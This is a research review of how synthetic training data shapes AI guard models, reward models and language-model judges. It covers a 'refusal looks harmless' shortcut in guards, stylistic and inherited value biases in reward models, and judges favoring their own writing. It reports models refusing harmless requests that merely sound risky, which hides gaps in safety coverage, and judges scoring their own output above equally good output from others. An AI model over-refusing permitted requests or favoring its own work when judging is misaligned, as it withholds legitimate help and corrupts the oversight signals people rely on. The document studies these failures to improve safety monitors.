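*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of conversations between young people and chatbots, and a guard model trained on it. The researchers worked from a list of 91 specific risks, grouped into 11 categories. Fifteen people aged 13 to 21 shared 344 real conversations, which the researchers split into 3,999 short exchanges and labeled by hand. These exchanges covered only 66 of the risks, and 77% of the exchanges were safe, so the researchers generated more exchanges.

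GPT-4o first wrote scenarios for each risk, specifying the young person's age, gender, race and maturity, the chatbot's persona, and the situation. DeepSeek R1 then wrote a dialogue that showed the risk. The team chose R1 because it refused less often in their tests. The two models produced 1,572 conversations containing 8,802 exchanges. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 voted on whether each exchange showed the intended risk, and the team removed conversations in which no exchange did, leaving 8,450 exchanges.

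The synthetic conversations cover 78 of the 91 risks. Some of the missing risks, such as a company's inadequate privacy policy, can't appear in a dialogue. Another six are missing because the models consistently refused to write them, including child sexual exploitation, hate speech and teenagers using AI to produce violent content. For ethical reasons, Yu and colleagues chose not to write these examples by hand or trick a model into writing them. That is understandable, but it leaves gaps where a missed conversation could do the most harm.

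The test set came from the same two sources, so it has the same gaps. The finished guard caught 89% of unsafe exchanges, but this is little evidence about the six refused risks unless the real chats happened to include them. The guard did poorly on one category, users' misuse of AI, with an F1 of 0.57 out of 1. Yu and colleagues suggest that it had too few examples of extreme cases. The amount of data can't fully explain such differences, because the guard scored 0.81 on bias and stereotyping with 624 exchanges in the dataset and only 0.66 on self-harm and grooming with 1,173.

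Gaps can also have other causes. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildGuardMix, a large dataset for training guard models, built mostly with GPT-4. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) found that WildGuardMix contains little about child sexual abuse or suicide, as one would expect if GPT-4 had refused to write about them. But Ghosh and colleagues also had too few examples of sexual content involving minors in their own dataset, even though they took its prompts from existing collections.

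Safety training can also distort the harmless examples. Rao and colleagues found that models often refused harmless requests that merely sounded risky, so the researchers had to tell them explicitly to comply. Without that instruction, the dataset would have contained fewer good answers to such requests, and a guard model needs these examples to learn that such answers are acceptable.

### Real chats are mostly safe and synthetic ones mostly unsafe

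Yu and colleagues used the synthetic conversations to balance the real ones. Across the whole dataset, 61% of exchanges are unsafe, but the two sources are very different:

| Source | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 918 | 3,081 | 23% |
| Synthetic conversations | 6,701 | 1,749 | 79% |

A classifier could therefore do well by recognizing which exchanges a model wrote. Labeling every synthetic exchange unsafe and every real one safe would give 79% accuracy and an F1 of 0.83. The YouthSafe guard scored 0.88 on a test set with a similar mixture, and the best existing guard scored 0.74. The main results combine real and synthetic exchanges, so some of the guard's advantage may come from recognizing the source.

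That probably does not explain the whole advantage. Yu and colleagues also trained a version without the real chats, which had no real exchanges to contrast with the synthetic ones, and it still scored 0.85. But its precision fell from 0.88 to 0.80, so a larger share of its alarms were false. It may not have learned that human-sounding text is usually safe, or it may have learned less about how teenagers write. Scoring the guard on the real chats alone would be a better test.

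### Nearly every refusal has a harmless label

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two datasets that developers use to train guards to judge a chatbot's responses. One was WildGuardMix. The other was GR-Train, which Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, assembled from existing datasets and supplemented with reasoning by GPT-4o. The audit covered responses to harmful prompts and sorted them by whether the chatbot refused or complied and whether the response itself was harmful:

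| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labeled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labeled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labeled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labeled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

The probability that a response is harmful, given what the chatbot did, is then:

| | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| P(harmful given refusal) | 0 / 10,651 = 0 | 114 / 19,750 ≈ 0.006 |
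| P(harmful given compliance) | 8,341 / 10,635 ≈ 0.78 | 20,491 / 23,324 ≈ 0.88 |

A guard that labeled every refusal harmless and every other response harmful, without checking for dangerous content, would be right on 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

The two datasets are not independent evidence, because 68% of GR-Train's examples come from WildGuardMix. But the overlap doesn't explain the pattern. Even if GR-Train contains all 10,651 of WildGuardMix's refusals, at least 9,099 of its refusals come from elsewhere, and at most 1.3% of those have a harmful label.

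A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request has usually said nothing dangerous. But a response can contain both a refusal and harmful material, and the datasets have almost no examples with both labels. Guard models trained on such data learn to treat refusal as a sign of harmlessness, so they misjudge some harmful responses as harmless.

WildGuardMix may have no refusals labeled harmful partly because of how its responses were labeled. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label them and prompted it to judge harmfulness only when a response was not a refusal. They also instructed human annotators to count some responses that mix refusal with an answer as compliance. Some of the 8,341 harmful responses may therefore contain refusal language, which would make that language a less reliable predictor of harmlessness than the refusal label.

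### Who wrote the harmful responses

Feng and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how developers generate responses. Safety-trained models tend to refuse harmful prompts, so developers often use them for the harmless responses and use models without safety training for the harmful ones. If the schoolteacher asks how to get into her neighbor's router, for example, the safety-trained model may decline while the other explains how. The two responses then differ in content, in whether they contain a refusal, and in which model wrote them. A guard could use any of these differences to predict the label.

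To get both refusals and compliant responses for WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues sent their synthetic prompts to the same eight models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three versions of Dolphin, a family of models modified to refuse less. They told the models to refuse or to comply, then used GPT-4 to recategorize responses that didn't match the instruction. If Llama 3 refused when told to comply, for example, its response would count as a refusal. Harmful responses therefore probably came disproportionately from the less restricted models, but the paper doesn't count responses by model.

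In one small part of the dataset, where users ask for several things at once, each response's label does correspond to the model that wrote it. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 for the refusals and harmless answers, and the other models for the harmful answers, which GPT-4 would have refused to write.

The audit measured only the link between refusals and labels, so nobody knows whether guards also learned to recognize the generators. A developer could prevent that by having one helpful-only model write both sides, as Martin and Roger did, or by balancing each generator's labels.

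### Whether the training data caused the errors

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards for the refusal shortcut. In the table, the failure rate is the share of 282 harmful responses that a guard misjudged. The control rate estimates how many errors the test would produce without the shortcut.

| Guard | Training data | Failure rate | Control rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
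| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

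The guards trained on the two audited datasets have three of the four highest failure rates. The two guards based on Aegis2.0 barely exceed their control rates. The imbalance would produce this pattern if it caused the shortcut, but the groups also differ in other ways. WildGuard is a Mistral model that answers directly, while GuardReasoner is a Llama model that writes out its reasoning first. The data for the second Aegis2.0 guard comes from *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), which used reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-4o.

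The fairest comparison is between GuardReasoner 8B and the Nemotron guard of the same size, since both are Llama models. Subtracting the control rates leaves 10.3 points for GuardReasoner and 0.3 for Nemotron, but only GuardReasoner was trained to reason. Size matters too, since the smaller of the two GuardReasoner models failed more often despite being trained on the same dataset.

The guards with undisclosed training data also show the effect. Llama Guard 3 1B failed more often than GuardReasoner 8B, and its failure rate reached 39% in another version of the test. Its training data may be similarly unbalanced, or guards may acquire the shortcut another way, such as from a base model that already associates refusals with safety. We can't tell from the test which explanation is correct.

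It is also unclear what made Aegis2.0 different. Ghosh and colleagues originally had Mistral 7B write both the safe and the harmful responses. It complied with so many harmful prompts that the dataset contained few refusals, so they had Gemma 2 27B write 5,200 more safe responses. Some of these refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences or steer the conversation elsewhere.

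Feng and colleagues point to this variety as the relevant difference. It could help, because a guard trained on many kinds of safe response may rely less on refusals as the sign of safety. But all 5,200 additions are labeled safe, so they include no harmful responses containing refusals. They also introduce a new link between authorship and label, since everything Gemma wrote is labeled safe. The protection might instead come from the original responses, where the same model wrote both sides.

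Ghosh and colleagues trained guards with and without the additions, but tested them only on ordinary benchmarks. The additions raised the average F1 on outside tests from 0.803 to 0.808 and lowered the score for responses on their own test from 0.876 to 0.866. Running Feng and colleagues' test on both versions would show whether the additions reduce the shortcut. To test the imbalance itself, a developer could train the same base model on WildGuardMix with and without new examples of refusals that are also harmful. Reweighting wouldn't work, because WildGuardMix has no such examples. GR-Train has 114, but each would have to count about 172 times to balance the harmless refusals, and a guard might memorize them.

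### Suppressing the shortcut inside a guard

Feng and colleagues also developed a repair that doesn't require new training data for the whole guard. They left its weights alone and learned an on-off switch for each attention head and each neuron, which are small components inside the model. The training objective divided the components into a part to keep and a part to remove:

loss = 10 × (kept part's error on correct behavior) + (removed part's error in reproducing the shortcut) + 10 × (size of the removed part)

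The first term preserves the guard's normal judgments, the second collects the components behind the mistakes, and the third keeps that collection small. Feng and colleagues then permanently switched off the collected components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

Repairing the seven guards that were not based on Aegis2.0 reduced their average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, slightly below the average control rate before the repair. Failures also fell from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, a dataset not used to choose the components. The guards still recognized genuine refusals about as well as before. GuardReasoner benefited least, and its smaller version still failed 11.7% of the time.

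Average F1 on unaltered responses barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0 out of 100, but most of the repaired guards flagged more harmless responses as well as catching more harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 1B's scores imply that its false alarms rose from 79 to 168 out of 1,406 harmless responses. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the guards more likely to label any response harmful. The repair also worked on guards whose training data is undisclosed, so it is evidence about which components produce the shortcut, but not about whether the training data caused it.

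## Reward models and the habits of the models behind them

A guard model that treats refusals as harmless may have learned this from its training data or inherited it from its base model. Researchers can separate these sources more easily in reward models, because several groups have trained different base models on the same preference data. That data can teach a reward model to favor a style, and a base model can pass on a preference that no training example contains. Most of the evidence concerns everyday questions rather than safety dialogues, but language models wrote most of the main dataset, often including both sides of the exchange.

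### Five stylistic biases

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on five habits of model-written text: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). In their example of jargon, an answer about exercise mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of healthy blood pressure.

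Long answers differ from short ones in more than length, so comparing the scores of ordinary answers wouldn't isolate the effect of length. The team instead had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add one feature, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They used 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair.

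They then measured how often a reward model scored the version with the feature higher, and how often its choice differed from the human majority. Random choices would differ from the majority in about half of the pairs.

The four reward models, two built on Llama and two on Gemma, chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often and disagreed with the reward models on only 12.6% of pairs. The gap was larger for length, where reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

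The result for vagueness is less certain. The questions were technical, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves, and they had already classed vagueness as a flaw. In the paper's example, the vague answer is also organized under labels such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is in prose, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure.

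### Who wrote and ranked the training data

To find the source of these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, which all four reward models were trained on. When only one response in a pair was a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

They describe these as human preferences, but most of them aren't. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled the data from existing collections and list who wrote and ranked each part:

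| Collection | Pairs | Writers | Ranked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | "Human" |

The last entry is doubtful. Liu and colleagues built the WildGuardMix pairs by rule, preferring a refusal for every harmful prompt and compliance for every harmless one. The rule relied on the training set's labels, and GPT-4 had supplied those for the responses. People therefore ranked at most 17% of the Skywork pairs, and probably closer to 9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version with about 5,000 fewer Llama pairs, which hardly changes the proportions.

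The Magpie pairs, 73% of the total, are fully synthetic dialogue. Llama receives only the text that comes before a user's message, then writes the message and the answers. ArmoRM scored five answers to each message, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the preferred and rejected responses. ArmoRM is itself built on a Llama 3 8B reward model, according to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), so the model that wrote the answers and the model that scored them both belong to the Llama family.

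Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from the small 8B model above those from the 70B models. They suspected a rating bias, so they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models. This changed which pairs entered the dataset, but not which answer in a pair counted as better.

The 65.5% figure for lists therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's choices, which were then used to train the next generation of reward models. People might have made similar choices about lists, but probably not about jargon. They rejected jargon in about four out of five test pairs, although ordinary pairs also differ in other ways.

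The same Llama model wrote both answers in each Magpie pair, so a reward model can't lower its loss by recognizing which model wrote an answer. Many safety datasets lack this protection.

Liu and colleagues found that training their reward model on all the adversarial safety pairs from WildGuardMix hurt its general performance, so they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the model had already ranked correctly. This avoided the loss but also discarded the examples most likely to correct the model's mistakes about safety.

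Giving the labeling model written principles doesn't necessarily keep its habits out of the data. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named qualities, so its preferences are easy to read from the weights. When this reward model was fitted to preference labels that Gemma produced under Claude's constitution, it gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it.

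### How much the data explains

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. On the test pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36 on average).

The explanation works best for jargon, where the training labels are biased in the same direction as the reward models. It works less well for vagueness and length, whose correlations with the training labels were about the same as their correlations with people's choices on the test pairs. The labels therefore don't obviously explain why a reward model would diverge from people on these features. A reward model could still favor a feature because of its association with another one, as it might favor vagueness because of its association with lists.

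The four reward models were also not compared with reward models trained on other data. Two of the four belong to the GRM family, whose developers trained it on both Skywork and a separate mixture of about 632,000 pairs. A developer could test the explanation directly by training the same base model twice, once on the original data and once on a version in which list and prose answers win equally often.

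### Training against the biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added examples that penalize each feature. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, and GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to include it. The preferred response stayed the same. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with ordinary chatbot comparisons added, were enough to change the reward models' behavior. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

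| Feature | Choosing the version with the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often reward models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. But agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not been choosing structure or sycophancy more often than people did, so there was no excess preference for a penalty to correct.

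This success shows that more data can reduce a bias, but not that the original data caused it. The new pairs also add a link between authorship and label, because GPT-4o rewrote only rejected responses. A reward model could learn to mark down anything that sounds like GPT-4o. That wouldn't have helped on the test, where GPT-4o had written both versions. However, the team used the same rewriting instructions for training and testing, so the reward models may have learned to recognize text produced by those instructions. A test with vague answers written by people would show how far the improvement extends.

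### Biases that persist or move

Developers now use much more preference data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models guided by human-verified labels curated a pool of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of which were used for training. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested three of the resulting reward models and two others, and still found stylistic biases in all five.

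Length bias had reversed in several newer reward models. Fein and colleagues tested models on school math problems, each with a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer averaging 477 words. An older model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones penalized padding so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the old bias and had apparently overcorrected.

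The reward models also penalized hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over wrong answers dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to sound certain when it shouldn't.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases inside the reward model, without retraining it. Before producing a score, a reward model represents the whole response as a list of numbers, *h*. They averaged *h* over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction *p* of length 1. They then subtracted the part of *h* that lies along it:

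*h*(new) = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

The score can no longer depend on that direction. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer position, but didn't work well for sycophancy or for sensitivity to the styles of particular language models. The last two biases apparently don't lie along a single direction.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot using one of the newer Skywork reward models and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty, so ordinary training on the reward model wasn't responsible.

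A fixed set of test answers can't reveal this problem, because the new habit appears only once a chatbot has been trained to seek high scores. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found that none came with enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved. The same doubt applies to the counterfactual training, which Bharadwaj and colleagues evaluated on fixed pairs and RewardBench. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores were not consistently less biased about social groups.

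### A lean toward related models

Reward models also tend to favor text from models related to them. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined this with 977 prompts and answers from eight models. They built their reward models on Llama, Qwen and Tulu, a family that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama.

A Qwen-based reward model may rank Qwen's answers first because they are the best, so Malik and colleagues compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. They used ranks because each reward model scores on its own scale. Suppose Qwen's answers rank third on average with Qwen-based reward models and fourth with Llama-based ones. The answers are identical, so their quality can't explain the difference.

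All three groups of reward models showed a slight but statistically significant preference for answers from their own base model or its family. Training data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers written by Tulu, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork data did. The preference for the base model or its family remained when Malik and colleagues looked at each dataset separately.

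It is less clear whether the reward models favor a familiar style or content that matches what their base models learned. If a base model has learned a false claim about routers, a generator built on it could repeat the claim in an answer, and a reward model built on it could give another model's answer a higher score for making the same claim. Either way, when two generators write the candidate replies to a prompt, the choice of base for the reward model gives one of them a small advantage.

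Developers also have a practical reason to keep reward models and chatbots in the same family. When Malik and colleagues used reward models to train a Tulu chatbot, the best Tulu-based ones raised its average test score from 54.1 to about 60. Llama-based reward models that did better on the benchmark raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. A developer who follows this result will build both systems from related weights, which makes the reward model less likely to correct a habit they share.

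### "Freedom" and "Love"

The preference for related text could still be a matter of style. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in values instead. They used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model is given a question and scores every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. This is feasible because a vocabulary is small enough to cover in full, unlike the set of all possible paragraphs.

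In a 2025 study, some of the same researchers used two reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained both with the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom".

To check whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computation, theyscored only words from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values, instead of the full vocabulary. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love".

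Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A reward model that gave some words high scores whatever the question would not produce this reversal. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave weaker evidence because the pattern clearly reversed only for words about care, while words about authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same pattern for both kinds of question.

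The effect sizes for agency and communion were moderate, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the values follow a bell curve, a random value from the higher group exceeds a random value from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot. Even the Llama-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based ones averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

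The difference existed before anyone trained a reward model. Christian and colleagues measured how likely a small Llama model and a small Gemma model were to produce each word as an answer. They found the same pattern in the chatbot versions and in the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

### The reward implied by two models

Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between Llama and Gemma as a reward model in its own right. The idea comes from the mathematics of training a chatbot on a reward while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point. Let π₁(*y* | *x*) be the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to question *x*, and π₂(*y* | *x*) the probability after training. The best possible result of the training is

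π₂(*y* | *x*) = π₁(*y* | *x*) exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β ) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *r* is the reward, β sets how strongly training resists change, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log( π₂(*y* | *x*) / π₁(*y* | *x*) ) + *c*(*x*)

The term *c*(*x*) is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Developers normally start with a reward and train a model on it. Christian and colleagues worked backward to find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody made Llama from Gemma, so this implicit reward describes how the two models differ, not how either was trained.

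The raw log ratio has a practical flaw. It can be enormous for a meaningless token that both models almost never produce. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.52 |
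| Stray symbol | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The stray symbol has the highest log ratio but almost no weighted score, because no user would ever see it.

With the real models, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score of the 85,517 tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39. The lowest-scoring token was a formatting mark for bold text, so the bottom two scores reflected both a habit of style and a difference in values. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of seven Llama models with three Gemma models. These pairings are not independent confirmations, because models in a family share much of their training and every pairing used the question that had first revealed the contrast.

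Christian and colleagues checked the method on a difference they had created. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with ten words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score then ranked those ten words highest.

### Identical data, different base models

The ten public reward models came from several developers who used different data and training methods, which could have explained the differences between the models. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both.

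With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over roughly the first third, then stayed about the same without closing. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

Llama models had written most of the Skywork data, but the Llama-based reward model still moved toward communion. At least on this measure, then, the data did not simply pass on Llama's preference for agency.

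Christian and colleagues used a second data source, Unified Feedback, to vary the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 pairs nearly closed it. But the amount needed depends on the models. A reward model built on Qwen favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one. It still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs, and during training on Skywork its gap from them seemed to widen slightly.

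The GRM reward models, based on Llama and Gemma, still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. This may be because their training includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text and could also preserve its values. The 100,000 figure is also specific to the setup. Christian and colleagues trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, which may limit how far a reward model can move from its base. They also note that the gap could close for agency and communion while other, unmeasured gaps remain.

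### Why cleaning the dialogues can't remove it

A developer can find and correct a pattern in the text, such as a generator writing "please" only in harmless requests. But when two reward models trained on identical dialogues differ in their preference for "Freedom" or "Love", the cause lies outside the dialogues, and filtering them won't remove it. Replacing every generated dialogue with one written by people wouldn't remove it either.

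The base model's bias survives reward training because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within the dataset's pairs. Half of Skywork's Llama-written pairs are math problems, which contain little about whether independence matters more than friendship. Where the pairs provide no evidence, the reward model's scores depend on what the base model already associates with a good answer. Deleting biased pairs leaves even less evidence to override those associations.

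Suppose the schoolteacher wants to get into her hospitalized sister's router. One careful reply emphasizes the sister's right to decide who uses her equipment, while another emphasizes looking after family and suggests calling the sister together. If the policy and the training pairs don't settle which reply is better, a Llama-based reward model might score the first higher and a Gemma-based one the second. A chatbot trained with either reward model would then adopt a position that no developer chose. This is speculative, because the evidence for inherited values comes from very short answers, and nobody has tested whether the preference affects full replies to safety questions.

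Adding pairs that address the value in question can help where cleaning the data can't. The developer would have to decide the right balance between independence and relationships, since no base model is a neutral standard. To find which values need such a decision, a developer could train reward models from several base models on the same pairs and look for safety replies that they rank differently. Replies they all agree on would be less informative, because the base models may share a bias.

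## Whether language-model judges prefer their own writing

Reward models slightly favor text from their base model's family, and the judges that supply their training labels may have a similar bias. A judge decides which dialogues a filter keeps and which reply in a pair counts as better, so models are trained toward its preferences. If a judge favors its own writing and a developer uses it to compare replies from several generators, the reward model trained on those comparisons will favor that writing too.

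Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than equally good output from others. It is hard to measure because the outputs compared must be equal in quality, and early studies probably overstated it. Later studies that correct for quality still find some self-preference in many judges, and a preference for text from related models. Nearly all of this evidence concerns judgments of answer quality, and none of the studies below tested whether judges are more likely to label harmful responses harmless when the responses are their own rather than another model's.

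The bias affects training only if it raises the scores of some competing texts more than others. A fixed bonus for Llama's writing would cancel out if Llama wrote both replies in a pair, but not if Qwen wrote one of them or if a filter kept every dialogue scoring above a threshold.

### Recognizing and favoring one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges recognize the text they favor. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

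All three models favored their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. Panickssery and colleagues had no human quality ratings to compare with, but they could compare how two models judged the same pair of summaries. Suppose GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picks its own 45% of the time. If the two models always agreed, these rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 115%, so for some pairs each model picks its own summary. In the actual data, the sums also exceeded 100%.

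The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and both exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 articles. Each version's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them. Versions of the models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship.

Panickssery and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. The two prompts have almost the same form, so training a model to pick its own summary in answer to one may make it do so in answer to the other. Some of the judges also had few stable preferences. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

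### Why the raw rate is ambiguous

Many studies have measured self-preference by how often a judge picks its own answer. Let δ be the judge's lead in quality over its competitor, negative if its answers are worse, and let *b* be a bonus it gives its own writing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*). These scores are invented:

| | δ | *b* | Judge picks its own answer | Unbiased judge picks that answer |
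|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good writer, fair judge | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Average writer, biased judge | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 50% |
| Poor writer, very biased judge | −0.40 | 1.25 | 70% | 40% |

The raw rate is 70% in every row, and only the last column distinguishes the fair judge from the others. A reward model trained on the judge's labels cannot separate δ from *b* either, because the labels reflect only their sum.

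### Correcting for quality

The most direct correction is to estimate the last column. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averaged the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and subtracted the result from the judge's rate. These reference verdicts matched human ones on 74 of 100 pairs. The correction can change the conclusion. When Qwen2.5 72B was compared with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, and the reference judges picked them 54.5% of the time. Qwen's slight apparent self-preference relative to Llama therefore disappears after the correction.

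By this measure, small judges were far more biased than large ones. A Qwen judge with 0.5 billion parameters chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the reference judges did, while one with 14 billion chose its own only 2.1 points more often. However, a judge that picks at random could produce the larger figure. It would choose its own answers half the time. If those answers were so poor that the reference judges chose them only 8% of the time, its measured bias would be 42 points.

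Tasks with checkable answers make reference judges unnecessary. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, factual questions and programming tasks, and found that strong judges mostly favor their own answers because those answers are right. When exactly one of the two answers to a math problem was correct, about 97% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for its own answer were correct. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it picked its own 86% of the time in math and 73% of the time on factual questions. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this tendency.

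The 86% figure doesn't necessarily mean that the judge favored its own work. A model that makes an algebra mistake may also accept the same mistake from somebody else. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. They then measured how much more often the judge had picked its own:

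excess = P(picks its own bad answer) − P(picks another model's bad answer)

They reran four earlier studies this way, including the three just described. On average, judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

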